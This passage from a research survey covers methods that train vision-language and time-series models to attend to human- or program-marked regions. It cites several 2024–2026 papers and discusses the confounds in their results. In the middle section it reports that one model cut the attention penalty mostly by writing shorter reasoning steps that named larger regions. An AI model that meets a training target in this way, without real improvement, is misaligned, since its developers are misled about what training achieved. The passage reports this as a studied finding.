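More recent work has returned to training attention directly, in language models that also accept images. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) penalises the KL divergence between the attention that answer tokens give to the image and a map of the relevant parts. The map comes from the known positions of the shapes in artificial pictures, and from existing box or point annotations, smoothed over the image patches, in photographs. The paper reports better answers and internal features.

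Segmentation programs can draw the regions, so people don't have to. *Attention Guided Alignment in Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses them to make masks for 77,000 captioned images and about 150,000 further training examples. In the further examples, the masks depend on the question, since different questions may be about different parts of the same picture. Making targets this way takes much less human work, but the targets will include any mistakes the programs make.

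*Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) sets the attention target from the model's own reasoning. As the model writes each step, another program finds the objects named in it, and the penalty encourages the model to attend to those areas of the image. The paper reports that this did better than choosing areas from the image and question alone, in an evaluation with 25 benchmarks.

However, the model reduced the mismatch mostly by writing shorter steps that referred to larger regions, which fitted the attention it already had. When the researchers held the text constant, attention to the named regions did increase significantly. The choice of regions also seems to have mattered. The original model tended to attend to the edges of images, so almost any target nearer the middle might have helped, but training attention towards the centre did not account for the gains.

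Controls like this matter because a model can match human attention more closely without answering any better, as the experiment with shuffled gaze recordings showed.

### Time series and sound

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a heart trace, and a single value in it often means as little as a single pixel. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) notes that these data often lack obvious meaningful features, and that attribution scores are hard to interpret when many time points and channels contribute. It turns the scores into short, readable rules but doesn't use the rules to train the classifier. *Right on Time* (2024) does train time series models with constraints on their explanations.

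None of the experiments described here uses sound, so they provide no direct evidence about it. An audio model can be a transformer with attention weights, but the human marks may have to specify frequencies as well as times. A listener can mark the half-second that contains a word or a cough. But if the spurious feature is a faint hum from one hospital's recording equipment, it runs through the whole recording, and restricting the model to that half-second would not remove it.
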